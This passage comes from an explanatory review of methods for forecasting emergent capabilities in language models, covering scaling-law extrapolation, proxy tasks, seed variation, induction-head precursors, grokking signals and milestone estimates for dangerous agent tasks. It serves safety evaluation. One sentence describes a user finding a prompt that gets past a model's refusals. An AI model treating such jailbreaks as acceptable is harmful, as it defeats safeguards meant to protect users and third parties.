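They fit both formulas together to the scores of many fine-tuned models. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they then set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt rather than to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

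With made-up values of *k* = 0.01, *α* = 1.5 and *C* = 1.8, and natural logarithms, the thresholds would be:

| Examples *D* | Threshold *E* (loss) | How it is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.07 | measured by fine-tuning |
| 2,000 | 2.01 | measured by fine-tuning |
| 500 | 1.95 | measured by fine-tuning |
| 8 (in the prompt) | 1.83 | extrapolated |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.90 could measure the first three thresholds and forecast the fourth. The smallest amounts of data matter most to the forecast because they are closest to the case the developer is predicting.

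Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models, using copies saved at many points during training. They fitted the law to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not visibly gained the abilities, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which had. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. When they used all the saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, their predictions succeeded on all four benchmarks.

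They then removed the most advanced copies to find out how early the method would have worked:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Longest successful lead (compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

With even less advanced copies, the predictions failed, sometimes by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one prediction also narrowly failed between two that succeeded, and the lead in the table is counted from the earlier success. A forecaster at the time could not have known which predictions would be accurate.

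An error of 0.1 is also sizable compared with these leads. In another experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the researchers calculated that reducing the loss by about 0.15 would require growing the model from 70 to 325 billion parameters. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 could therefore put the required model size off by almost a factor of three. Such a forecast may be good enough to warn that an ability is near, but a developer can't use it to predict which of two planned models will have it first.

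This method does produce a probability. Snell and colleagues calculate a posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible threshold given the data. If 80% of that distribution lies above the loss a planned model will reach, there is an 80% probability that the model's score will have started to rise. The distributions mostly peaked near the true threshold, with a tail towards later emergence. However, they are only valid if the emergence law has the right form, and four benchmarks on one model series are too few to check their calibration. The probability also covers only the start of the rise. A developer who wants to predict when a model will reach 50% accuracy has to forecast the slope as well, which the method wasn't designed to do.

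The LLaMA 2 experiment used a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. None of the three models tested solved more than 0.16% of the problems without fine-tuning. The researchers forecast that the ability would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not verify this because it applies to a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data. They could check another prediction, that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the original did, and it was correct. For this comparison they measured both series' loss on the same outside text, because the losses on each series' own training data weren't comparable.

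Nobody knows exactly why the threshold moves. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has in some form, or it may speed up the learning of a new one. It may also work less well for agents that must combine many skills, because a small set of examples might not teach all of them. If the worry is misuse, successful fine-tuning can itself make the capability available, since anyone who can train the model on a few hundred examples may not need to wait for a larger one.

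### Related tasks as proxies

A model that can't yet use software tools may already answer reading-comprehension questions, and its score on those may partly predict how well it will later use tools. In *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for such proxy tasks. They took 17 pairs of finished models, each a base model and its chat version, and compared the pairs' scores on 42 common benchmarks with the chat models' scores on T-Eval, a test of tool use. A benchmark became a candidate proxy if the models that did well on it also tended to do well on T-Eval. Scores on reasoning and problem-solving tasks matched T-Eval scores most closely.

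They also wanted proxies that were not too noisy, so they trained eight small models, three on differently shuffled samples of the same dataset and five on different datasets. They favoured tasks whose scores varied much more between datasets than between shuffles. The forecast is a weighted average of a model's proxy scores.

The selection of tasks depends heavily on which models are compared. When the researchers drew random sets of ten models, only about half of the ten best-matching tasks stayed the same from one draw to the next. With sets of six models, the overlap was 33% to 37%, depending on the measure of correlation. Two lists of ten tasks picked at random from the 42 would overlap by 24% on average.

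Overfitting is easy with so few models. Even if 42 tasks were unrelated to tool use and to each other, there would be a 70% chance that at least one had a correlation above 0.8 with tool use across six models. Real benchmark scores are also correlated with each other, because better models tend to do better on almost everything. A high correlation may therefore reflect general ability rather than anything specific to tool use.

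The tasks that track tool use most closely may also be useless early on. GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval tracked it closely, but small models also struggle with them. The chosen proxies included CMMLU, a four-option exam on which every model in the main experiment scored between 24.7% and 25.5%, no better than guessing. The noise calculation also has problems, because several of the variances in the paper don't match the scores it lists. For two language-inference tasks rated as noisy, the listed scores give ratios of about 67 and 31 instead of the reported 2.9 and 0.9, so correcting the error would change the weights.

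In the final test, the weighted proxies ranked five models by tool use and got one of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Ranking by perplexity got four wrong. A random order would do as well as the proxies only 4% of the time, but the researchers tried three versions of their method, and the other two got two and four pairs wrong.

Their 2026 follow-up is a better test. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, trained models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters in six ways each and measured the proxies at four points during training. The number of wrongly ordered pairs, out of 15, was:

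| Training text seen | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (end) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The results on CIBench, a second tool-use test that wasn't used to choose the weights, are evidence against simple overfitting to T-Eval. The early errors are partly unavoidable, because half the training recipes differed from the other half only in a late adjustment of the learning rate. But the ranking became very accurate only after 89% of the training. By then, most of the money had been spent, although tool use was still negligible because it appeared only after a separate round of fine-tuning.

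The output is only a ranking. It can help a developer choose the most promising recipe, but it gives no probability that any of the models will be able to use tools, and all six could fail. The ranking also depends on the recipe staying the same between the measurement and the end of training.

Researchers have since looked for signals within individual problems. *PACE* (2026) proposes searching cheap benchmarks for questions that require planning, checking code, and other skills needed in expensive agent tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial steps when shown the expert's solution.

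The paper calculates 80 such measures and uses them to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks. On benchmarks held out from the selection, the selected single measure had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a formula using all 80 reached 0.81. Even the best single measure chosen with hindsight reached only 0.62. This is direct evidence that several precursors together can predict better than any one alone, although ranking finished models is easier than forecasting when an ability will appear. In a separate experiment, the researchers predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of existing methods.

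### Abilities produced by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeated sampling should be a good precursor signal here, because training can directly reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers adds no reasoning ability beyond what sampling can already find in the original model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a small experiment on 29 math problems that a model got wrong before the training and right afterwards when it always chose the likeliest next token. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and succeeded on 23.5% of single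 attempts on average. Sampling would therefore have missed none of these gains. But to judge how well sampling predicts gains, a forecaster also needs to know how many problems the original model could solve by sampling that the trained model still got wrong.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where sampling would have given no warning. A 4-billion-parameter model, asked to write programs for a puzzle in a newly invented programming language, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. That result is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300.

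Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed, because the model never produced one to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. When they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps before jumping to nearly 100%.

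In both cases the partial-credit score rose before the switch, but the ability appeared only afterward. To predict this from the score, a forecaster would also have needed to know which reward came next. Sampling heavily during the 450 steps might have given an earlier warning, since a success rate can rise a hundredfold and still stay under 1%. But even with a steady rise, the forecaster could not have predicted when the jump would come without having seen it in other runs.

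## Chance and internal signals within training runs

Two training runs with the same data, network design and settings can still end with different abilities if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Nobody can know the seed's effect before training starts, but during training a forecaster can look inside the network for signs of how the run is going.

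### The same recipe with different seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to find out how much the random seed matters. For one task, they trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They gave credit only for completely correct answers.

At many model sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high cluster. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, and someone who trains one model per size will usually see a similar jump. But the share of models that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those models.

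In this invented example, a successful run gets 80% of the answers right and a failed run gets none:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Most common outcome | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | failure | 8% |
| 2 | 25% | failure | 20% |
| 3 | 45% | failure | 36% |
| 4 | 65% | success | 52% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | success | 72% |

A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and luck determines the model size at which the jump occurs. The laboratory has a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

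In the addition experiment, highly successful runs first appeared suddenly, when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Success became typical only at larger sizes, so a forecaster who trains many small models might get an early warning from the few that succeed. If 10% of runs succeed, training 20 models gives an 88% chance of at least one success.

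Chance can also produce a U-shaped curve. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

The researchers also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over all answers, to check that exact-match scoring had not created the clusters. The models still formed clusters on this continuous measure.

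Because training a large language model from scratch with many seeds would cost too much, the researchers took models from the open Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They did this 80 times per mixture for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

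When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about chance level or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with only 10% exam questions. At 10%, the smaller models' loss on the exam questions also formed clusters, whereas the distribution of their ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

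A model that scores zero does worse than guessing, so it must be failing to produce valid answers. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. The original models had already learned the format before the researchers damaged them. These results are good evidence that chance can determine whether a language model recovers a skill, but weaker evidence about skills that no model has had before.

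### Attention patterns that appear at random times

The seed also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers and then the same sequence without its last number, which it has to supply. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

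The researchers traced the change to attention heads, which control how much information each token in a transformer receives from each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. In the next saved copy of the model, one head focused on the preceding token and another on the token to be copied. The probability of the right answer rose sharply over the same interval, so the jump was not just an effect of scoring against a pass mark.

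To test whether the new attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers transferred them to the copy saved just before the jump and left its weights unchanged. They first did this one head at a time to find the 16 heads with the largest effect. Transferring the patterns of all 16 together recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns. But the test can't be used to forecast the jump, because it requires patterns from a later model that already has the ability.

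Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why a network can train for a long time before it starts to learn a task. In one experiment, the network had to find a few relevant tokens in a long sequence. With the longest sequences, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When researchers biased its attention towards the correct tokens, it started learning after about 100 steps at every sequence length. Networks with more attention heads also learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

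The Pythia results come from simple tasks, each tested with a single example. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually. Saved copies of the model were also available only every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run, so a jump that looks instantaneous may have taken up to 1,000 steps.

### One run out of many possible ones

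When outcomes cluster, a forecast of the average score can predict a score that no model will get. In the invented example, the average at size 3 is 36%, but every model scores either 0% or 80%. It is more useful to forecast the probability that the run will succeed and, separately, the score to expect if it does, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. The first number is an event probability, based at this stage only on the recipe and the scale.

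A single frontier run has only one outcome, so it can't reveal the probability of success. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If three of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 7% to 65%.

Developers can train small models hundreds of times, but must then extrapolate the chance of success to a larger scale. In most of these experiments, success became more reliable as models grew. Seeds may therefore hardly matter for abilities well within a frontier model's capacity. They are likely to matter most for abilities only just coming within reach, which are also the ones forecasters most want to predict.

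If an internal signal distinguishes training runs that will gain an ability from those that won't, a forecaster can use it during a run to move a 45% forecast close to 0% or 100% well before the ability appears.

### Induction heads and their precursor

The best-studied example of such a signal comes before a simple copying ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe attention heads that continue a pattern the model has already seen in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains the word "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers:

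1. A previous-token head passes information about each token to the token after it. The position of "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises that word's probability.

The previous-token head is therefore a precursor for a known reason. The induction head can't work in this way without it.

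In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which for large models is 1% to 2% of the run. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models improved this way only when Olsson and colleagues changed the design to give each head direct access to the preceding token, which also made deeper models improve earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. In large models, the evidence that induction heads cause this ability was only correlational.

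The training settings alone predict roughly when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of updates to the weights before the heads start to form, *B* is the number of text sequences per update, and *C* is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of sequences reduces the updates by 23%, but the model then processes 55% more text before the heads form.

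Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Part of that correlation is automatic, because both numbers include the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

The formula may not apply to other kinds of data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal artificial task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. In the formula for natural text, by contrast, longer sequences reduce the number of updates needed. This may be because longer passages of real text contain more repetition to learn from, while longer sequences in an artificial task may only add places to search.

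The formula also predicts the same time for every seed at a given batch size and sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds at each of six settings and found little variation between seeds. A forecaster needs a measurement from each run to predict the remaining differences.

### Forecasting individual runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head could provide that measurement. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. Howe counted copying as having emerged when a model predicted repeated random sequences better by at least 2 nats on two consecutive checks. A gain of 2 nats means giving the correct tokens about seven times as much probability.

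All 30 models learned to copy, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal was the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reaching a score of 0.10. Models reached this threshold in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The signal came a median of 975 steps before a model learned to copy, about 15% of the steps it took to learn.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the best threshold in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared. An alarm that goes off while the ability is appearing can rank the runs perfectly and still be useless as a warning, so Howe reports both the correlation and the lead.

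Howe used half the runs to measure how much the delay between the alarm and copying varied, and the other half to test a forecast based on those measurements. The forecast, that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, held in all 15 test runs. This range is 300 steps wide. Without the alarm, a forecaster who knew the outcomes of earlier runs could only have narrowed it to about 1,750 steps.

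Howe then fixed the rules and tested them on new runs with different settings:

| Test | Change from the first experiment | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test 1 | wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test 2 | a new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test 3 | a new learning rate, using a revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

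The intervals were meant to contain 90% of events. Across the blind tests, 24 of 25 events fell inside them, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

Models that other groups trained show the same order of events. After 1.07 billion training tokens, Pythia models had a clear previous-token head but almost no copying ability. By the next saved checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they had both. Two generations of OLMo, another open model family, also developed the previous-token head before the copying ability.

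But researchers can't use these models to test forecasts for individual runs because, as Howe notes, the public suites in the study contain only one run per setting. Some Pythia models have ten seeds per size, but their saved copies around that time are from steps 512 and 1,000, too far apart to measure small differences between seeds. Howe also found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, so a forecast needs to specify whether an ability must last until the end of training.

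### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the event never happens, so Howe created 15. In ten, Howe removed all repetition from the training text, so learning to copy wouldn't help the network. In the other five, the network had only one layer and couldn't form the two-step circuit. The alarm didn't go off in any of these runs.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. It didn't, because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, and a network can learn that without a previous-token head. Howe therefore designed a second language in which each token depended on the two before it, which made a previous-token head useful even if the network never learned to copy.

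In this language, the alarm went off in all ten runs where copying was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400. If a forecaster mixed these runs with ten in which copying could develop, the previous-token head would appear in all 20. Finding the head in a run would then leave the probability of copying at 50%, the same as before the measurement.

A combined alarm worked much better. It went off only when the previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's behaviour appeared at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying did develop, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs developed copying, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

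The behavioural signal wasn't reliable alone either. It briefly gave a false alarm in two of those ten runs, and in the first language its timing had shown no relation to when copying appeared (a correlation of −0.03). Relying on either signal alone would have led to some errors that the other ruled out.

Zero false alarms in ten runs is still weak evidence of a low rate, because the true rate could be as high as about 26%. Howe reports no false alarms for the appropriate alarm across 33 blocked runs in both languages, which lowers the limit to about 9% if the runs are comparable.

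The blocked runs also differ from the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied. Howe made copying impossible in some runs, and every run in the first experiment that could learn to copy did so. The alarm therefore distinguished runs that could not succeed from runs that did, and predicted when the successful ones would learn to copy. A harder test would use models that can all learn the ability but only sometimes do. The smaller Pythia models that failed the number-sequence task might be suitable if someone retrained them and saved checkpoints more often.

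### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The forecast of about 975 steps after the alarm depended on how fast the model was learning. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A developer who halved either setting but still used the 975-step forecast would have expected the ability too early.

Howe then looked for a pattern that held across settings. In 80 runs, the alarm sounded after 74% to 90% of the time to the event, with a median of 84%. This gives the rule

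event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time.

Howe found this ratio after seeing the data, so it had to be tested again. For the third blind test, Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and trained five models at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside that range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times.

For an alarm at step 5,500, however, the ratio gives a wide range, from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. This is nearly as wide as the spread of event times in the first experiment and more than four times as wide as the interval from the fixed delay. The ratio is useful when a change of settings could alter the speed of learning, but a developer who repeats one recipe would do better with the fixed delay. Nobody knows why the ratio is close to 1.19 or whether it applies to other abilities.

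Howe's study is a preprint, and Howe, an independent researcher, designed, ran and scored all the tests alone. Howe posted the rules and predictions publicly before the relevant runs, which makes them harder to adjust afterwards, but no outside organisation held the registrations. The experiments cover one simple ability in very small networks, and previous research had already identified its precursor. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows what to measure. A frontier developer would also need comparable runs for calibration, including some in which the ability can't form.

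### Early signals of grokking

Grokking is harder to predict from a network's performance alone, since thousands of training steps can pass between memorising and generalising. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. They found that the finished network represented each number as a set of rotations at only five frequencies, added the rotations, and read off the answer.

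This let the researchers look for the same method in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy performed with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The network memorised its examples during about the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method grew steadily while performance on new sums stayed poor. Performance jumped only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

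These measurements are progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour. They show that the network was making progress for thousands of steps before the jump. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that progress measures usually depend on this kind of hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

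Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowledge of the finished network. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the same kind of arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Across these combinations, the amount of oscillation in the training loss during the first 400 steps showed a similar pattern to the network's performance on new problems after 10,000 steps.

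This signal could save researchers from continuing runs that are unlikely to generalise. However, it predicts whether a network will generalise, not when, and the researchers didn't turn it into an alarm with a measured false-alarm rate. They also warn that a high learning rate can increase oscillations without leading to grokking.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a ratio calculated from a network's internal activity as a warning that useful structure is about to form. Yang also studied sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to split another model's activity into separate features. After 5% of training, Yang could predict which features would end up matching a single part of speech most closely. That is early in training, but the result concerns how easily people can interpret features, which is different from what a model can do.

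In Howe's own work on grokking, one probe that also used only internal activity seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms in new runs designed to check it. The probe had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training procedure, and those changes happened to affect when grokking occurred.

Combining more signals didn't always help either. On networks that classified handwritten digits, a forecaster fitted to several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under ordinary training. When Howe changed the training so that the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress, the forecaster's warning time fell sharply. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still worked, but gave more false alarms. Howe got the best compromise by pairing that probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown grokking could occur. The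 combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events under the changed training.

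## Building an overall probability from the steps of a task

The training-run experiments dealt with simple abilities, such as copying a sequence or adding two numbers, but many of the abilities that worry developers involve long tasks, such as an agent setting up its own servers or acquiring money. An agent may fail such a task in every test and still have a small chance of completing it. Developers can estimate that chance by testing the agent on each part of the task separately and multiplying the success rates.

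### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Divide the task into milestones, which are steps that the agent has to complete in a fixed order.
2. Prepare a starting state for each milestone, with all the earlier ones already complete.
3. Start the agent several times from each prepared state and record how often it completes the next milestone.
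4. Multiply the success rates.

For a task with *k* milestones, the estimate is

P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁),

where *M*ᵢ means that the agent has completed milestone *i*.

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* gives the example of a task with two milestones. The agent completes each one 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in 400 runs. A test of 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of recording no success, and it provides little information about the second milestone because only about five runs get far enough to attempt it. Starting the agent 100 times at each milestone uses about the same compute, because each run covers only part of the task. In simulations, multiplying the two measured success rates gave an estimate with 9.5 times lower variance than the estimate from complete runs.

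"Implement paper", one of Phuong and colleagues' own tasks, had four milestones. Two early Gemini models, 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the published upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. Phuong and colleagues had assumed that before the test, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at each milestone, independently of the others. Given the failures, this assumption implied a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task was below the bound.

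Ten failures at a single milestone are much weaker evidence. An agent that succeeds 31% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so the one-sided 97.5% upper bound for one milestone is 31%. The bound for the whole task is far lower because the agent has to succeed at all four milestones, and the four success rates are unlikely to all be near their upper bounds.

Forty failed runs of the complete task would give an upper bound of about 9% on the probability of success. Spreading the same number of failures over four milestones gives a bound more than 200 times lower. The extra precision comes from assuming that the milestones succeed or fail independently, which the test doesn't check.

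### How the estimates compare with complete runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks, most of which agents completed often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. The agents used GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, and each task had between two and eight milestones. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and started the agent 100 times at each milestone. They took the starting states from the agent's own successful work on the earlier milestones rather than from a human-written solution.

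They counted successes in the complete runs in two ways. The strict count required the right answer at every milestone in the right order, as the method assumes. The other count looked only at the final answer. Half of the tasks gave these results:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Complete runs, strict count | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
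| Marathon arithmetic | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Puzzles hidden in folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volumes | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict count, the measured rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, it was outside for seven, and the estimate was too low for all ten. Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 100 runs. On the freon task, the agent got the right answer 91% of the time and the interval's upper limit was 65%, a gap too large to be due to chance.

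Evaluators need the method for tasks that agents almost never complete, so the hardest task in the set is the most relevant. The estimate for that task was also the furthest off in relative terms. The agent gave the right final answer in 3% of complete runs, ten times the estimate's upper limit.

Phuong and colleagues have another method for milestones that the agent never completes. Before each action, the agent generates several options, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that looks helpful. Picking option number *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even picking the first option halves the estimate, although every option might have worked. On the repeated doubling task, this method estimated a 0.4% chance of success, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time. Picking the first option eight times in a row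 would give this estimate, since (1/2)⁸ is about 0.4%.

### Other routes, starting states and shared causes

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the correct overall probability if each rate is conditional on everything that happened earlier in the run. The estimates are inaccurate because the tests at each milestone don't reproduce those conditions.

The milestones describe one route to the goal, but the chance of completing the task is the sum of the probabilities of all routes. The researchers' longer post gives several examples of routes that the estimate omits. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, an agent could install a piece of software before signing up for an online service, although the milestones list these steps in the opposite order. In one of the post's own tasks, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a one in twelve chance of guessing the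 next answer. In another, the researchers expected the agent to calculate in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour.

Milestones work better for a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. It is hard to think of another order or a way to skip a step. But most dangerous tasks are more open-ended. If an agent had a 1% chance of finding and completing a shortcut, its true chance of success would be at least 27 times the bound of 1 in 2,700, even if the evaluators had measured the planned route accurately.

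The starting state can distort the estimate in either direction. In the program-editing task, only seven of 100 runs completed the first milestone, and the work in all seven looked poor. The overall estimate was 0.1% when the researchers started the second milestone from that work, and 4.3% when they started it from a human-written solution. The strict count from complete runs was 1%. The human-written solution may have made the second milestone too easy, while the seven poor solutions, each used about 14 times, were a very small sample of the states an agent might reach.

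The third problem is that success at different steps can have a common cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a hidden factor that is favourable with probability *r*. The agent succeeds at every step if the factor is favourable and fails at every step if not. The factor might be whether a user has found a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. In separate tests of two steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability *r*, so multiplying gives *r*². But in a complete run, success at the first step means the factor is favourable, so the agent will also succeed at the second. The probability of completing both is therefore *r*. If *r* is 10%, multiplying gives 1%, but the true probability is 10%.

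A shared cause this strong would remove the benefit of multiplying in the "Implement paper" test. Each milestone would have the same success rate as the whole task, so forty failures at a milestone would rule out only rates above about 9%, the same as forty failures at the whole task.

Variation between tasks has a milder effect of the same kind. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent succeeds 35% of the time on average across a hard task and an easy one. It has a 19% chance of succeeding twice in a row on whichever task a user brings, but squaring the average gives only 12%. In *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), Peng, Lyu and colleagues recommend multiplying the success rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

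### When the separate steps are too easy

An agent may also do worse on a long task than its results on the separate steps suggest. Its early mistakes stay in the files it is editing, and a growing record of past actions can distract it. Peng and colleagues propose measuring this with the "horizon residual",

Γ = ln(*P*_expected / *P*_observed),

where *P*_expected is the product of the success rates on separate steps and *P*_observed is the success rate in complete runs. Their example is an agent that has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when starting fresh. The expected rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent actually completes the task only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.4. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in complete runs, as the agents in Højmark and colleagues' experiment did.

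Measuring the residual takes many runs if success is rare. With 50 runs per repair and 100 complete runs, the standard error in this example would be about 0.33, mostly because only about ten of the complete runs succeed. If the agent never completes the task, the residual has no finite estimate.

Peng and colleagues cite two benchmarks in which the difference is large. One of them, SWE-Milestone, has 98 programming milestones. Agents score about 80% or higher when they start each milestone from a correct version of the program, but the best score is 38% when they build on their own earlier work. Ordinary accumulation of errors may explain part of this drop, since the 80% figure averages the scores on single milestones rather than multiplying the success rates of successive ones.

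ChainSWE is more informative because it compares accuracy on the same bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier ones in the chain had correct fixes, and 36.5% when they worked from their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix when they started from code with the correct earlier fixes. If success on each bug were independent, an agent would fix all three bugs in a typical chain 20% of the time at the higher accuracy and 5% at the lower.

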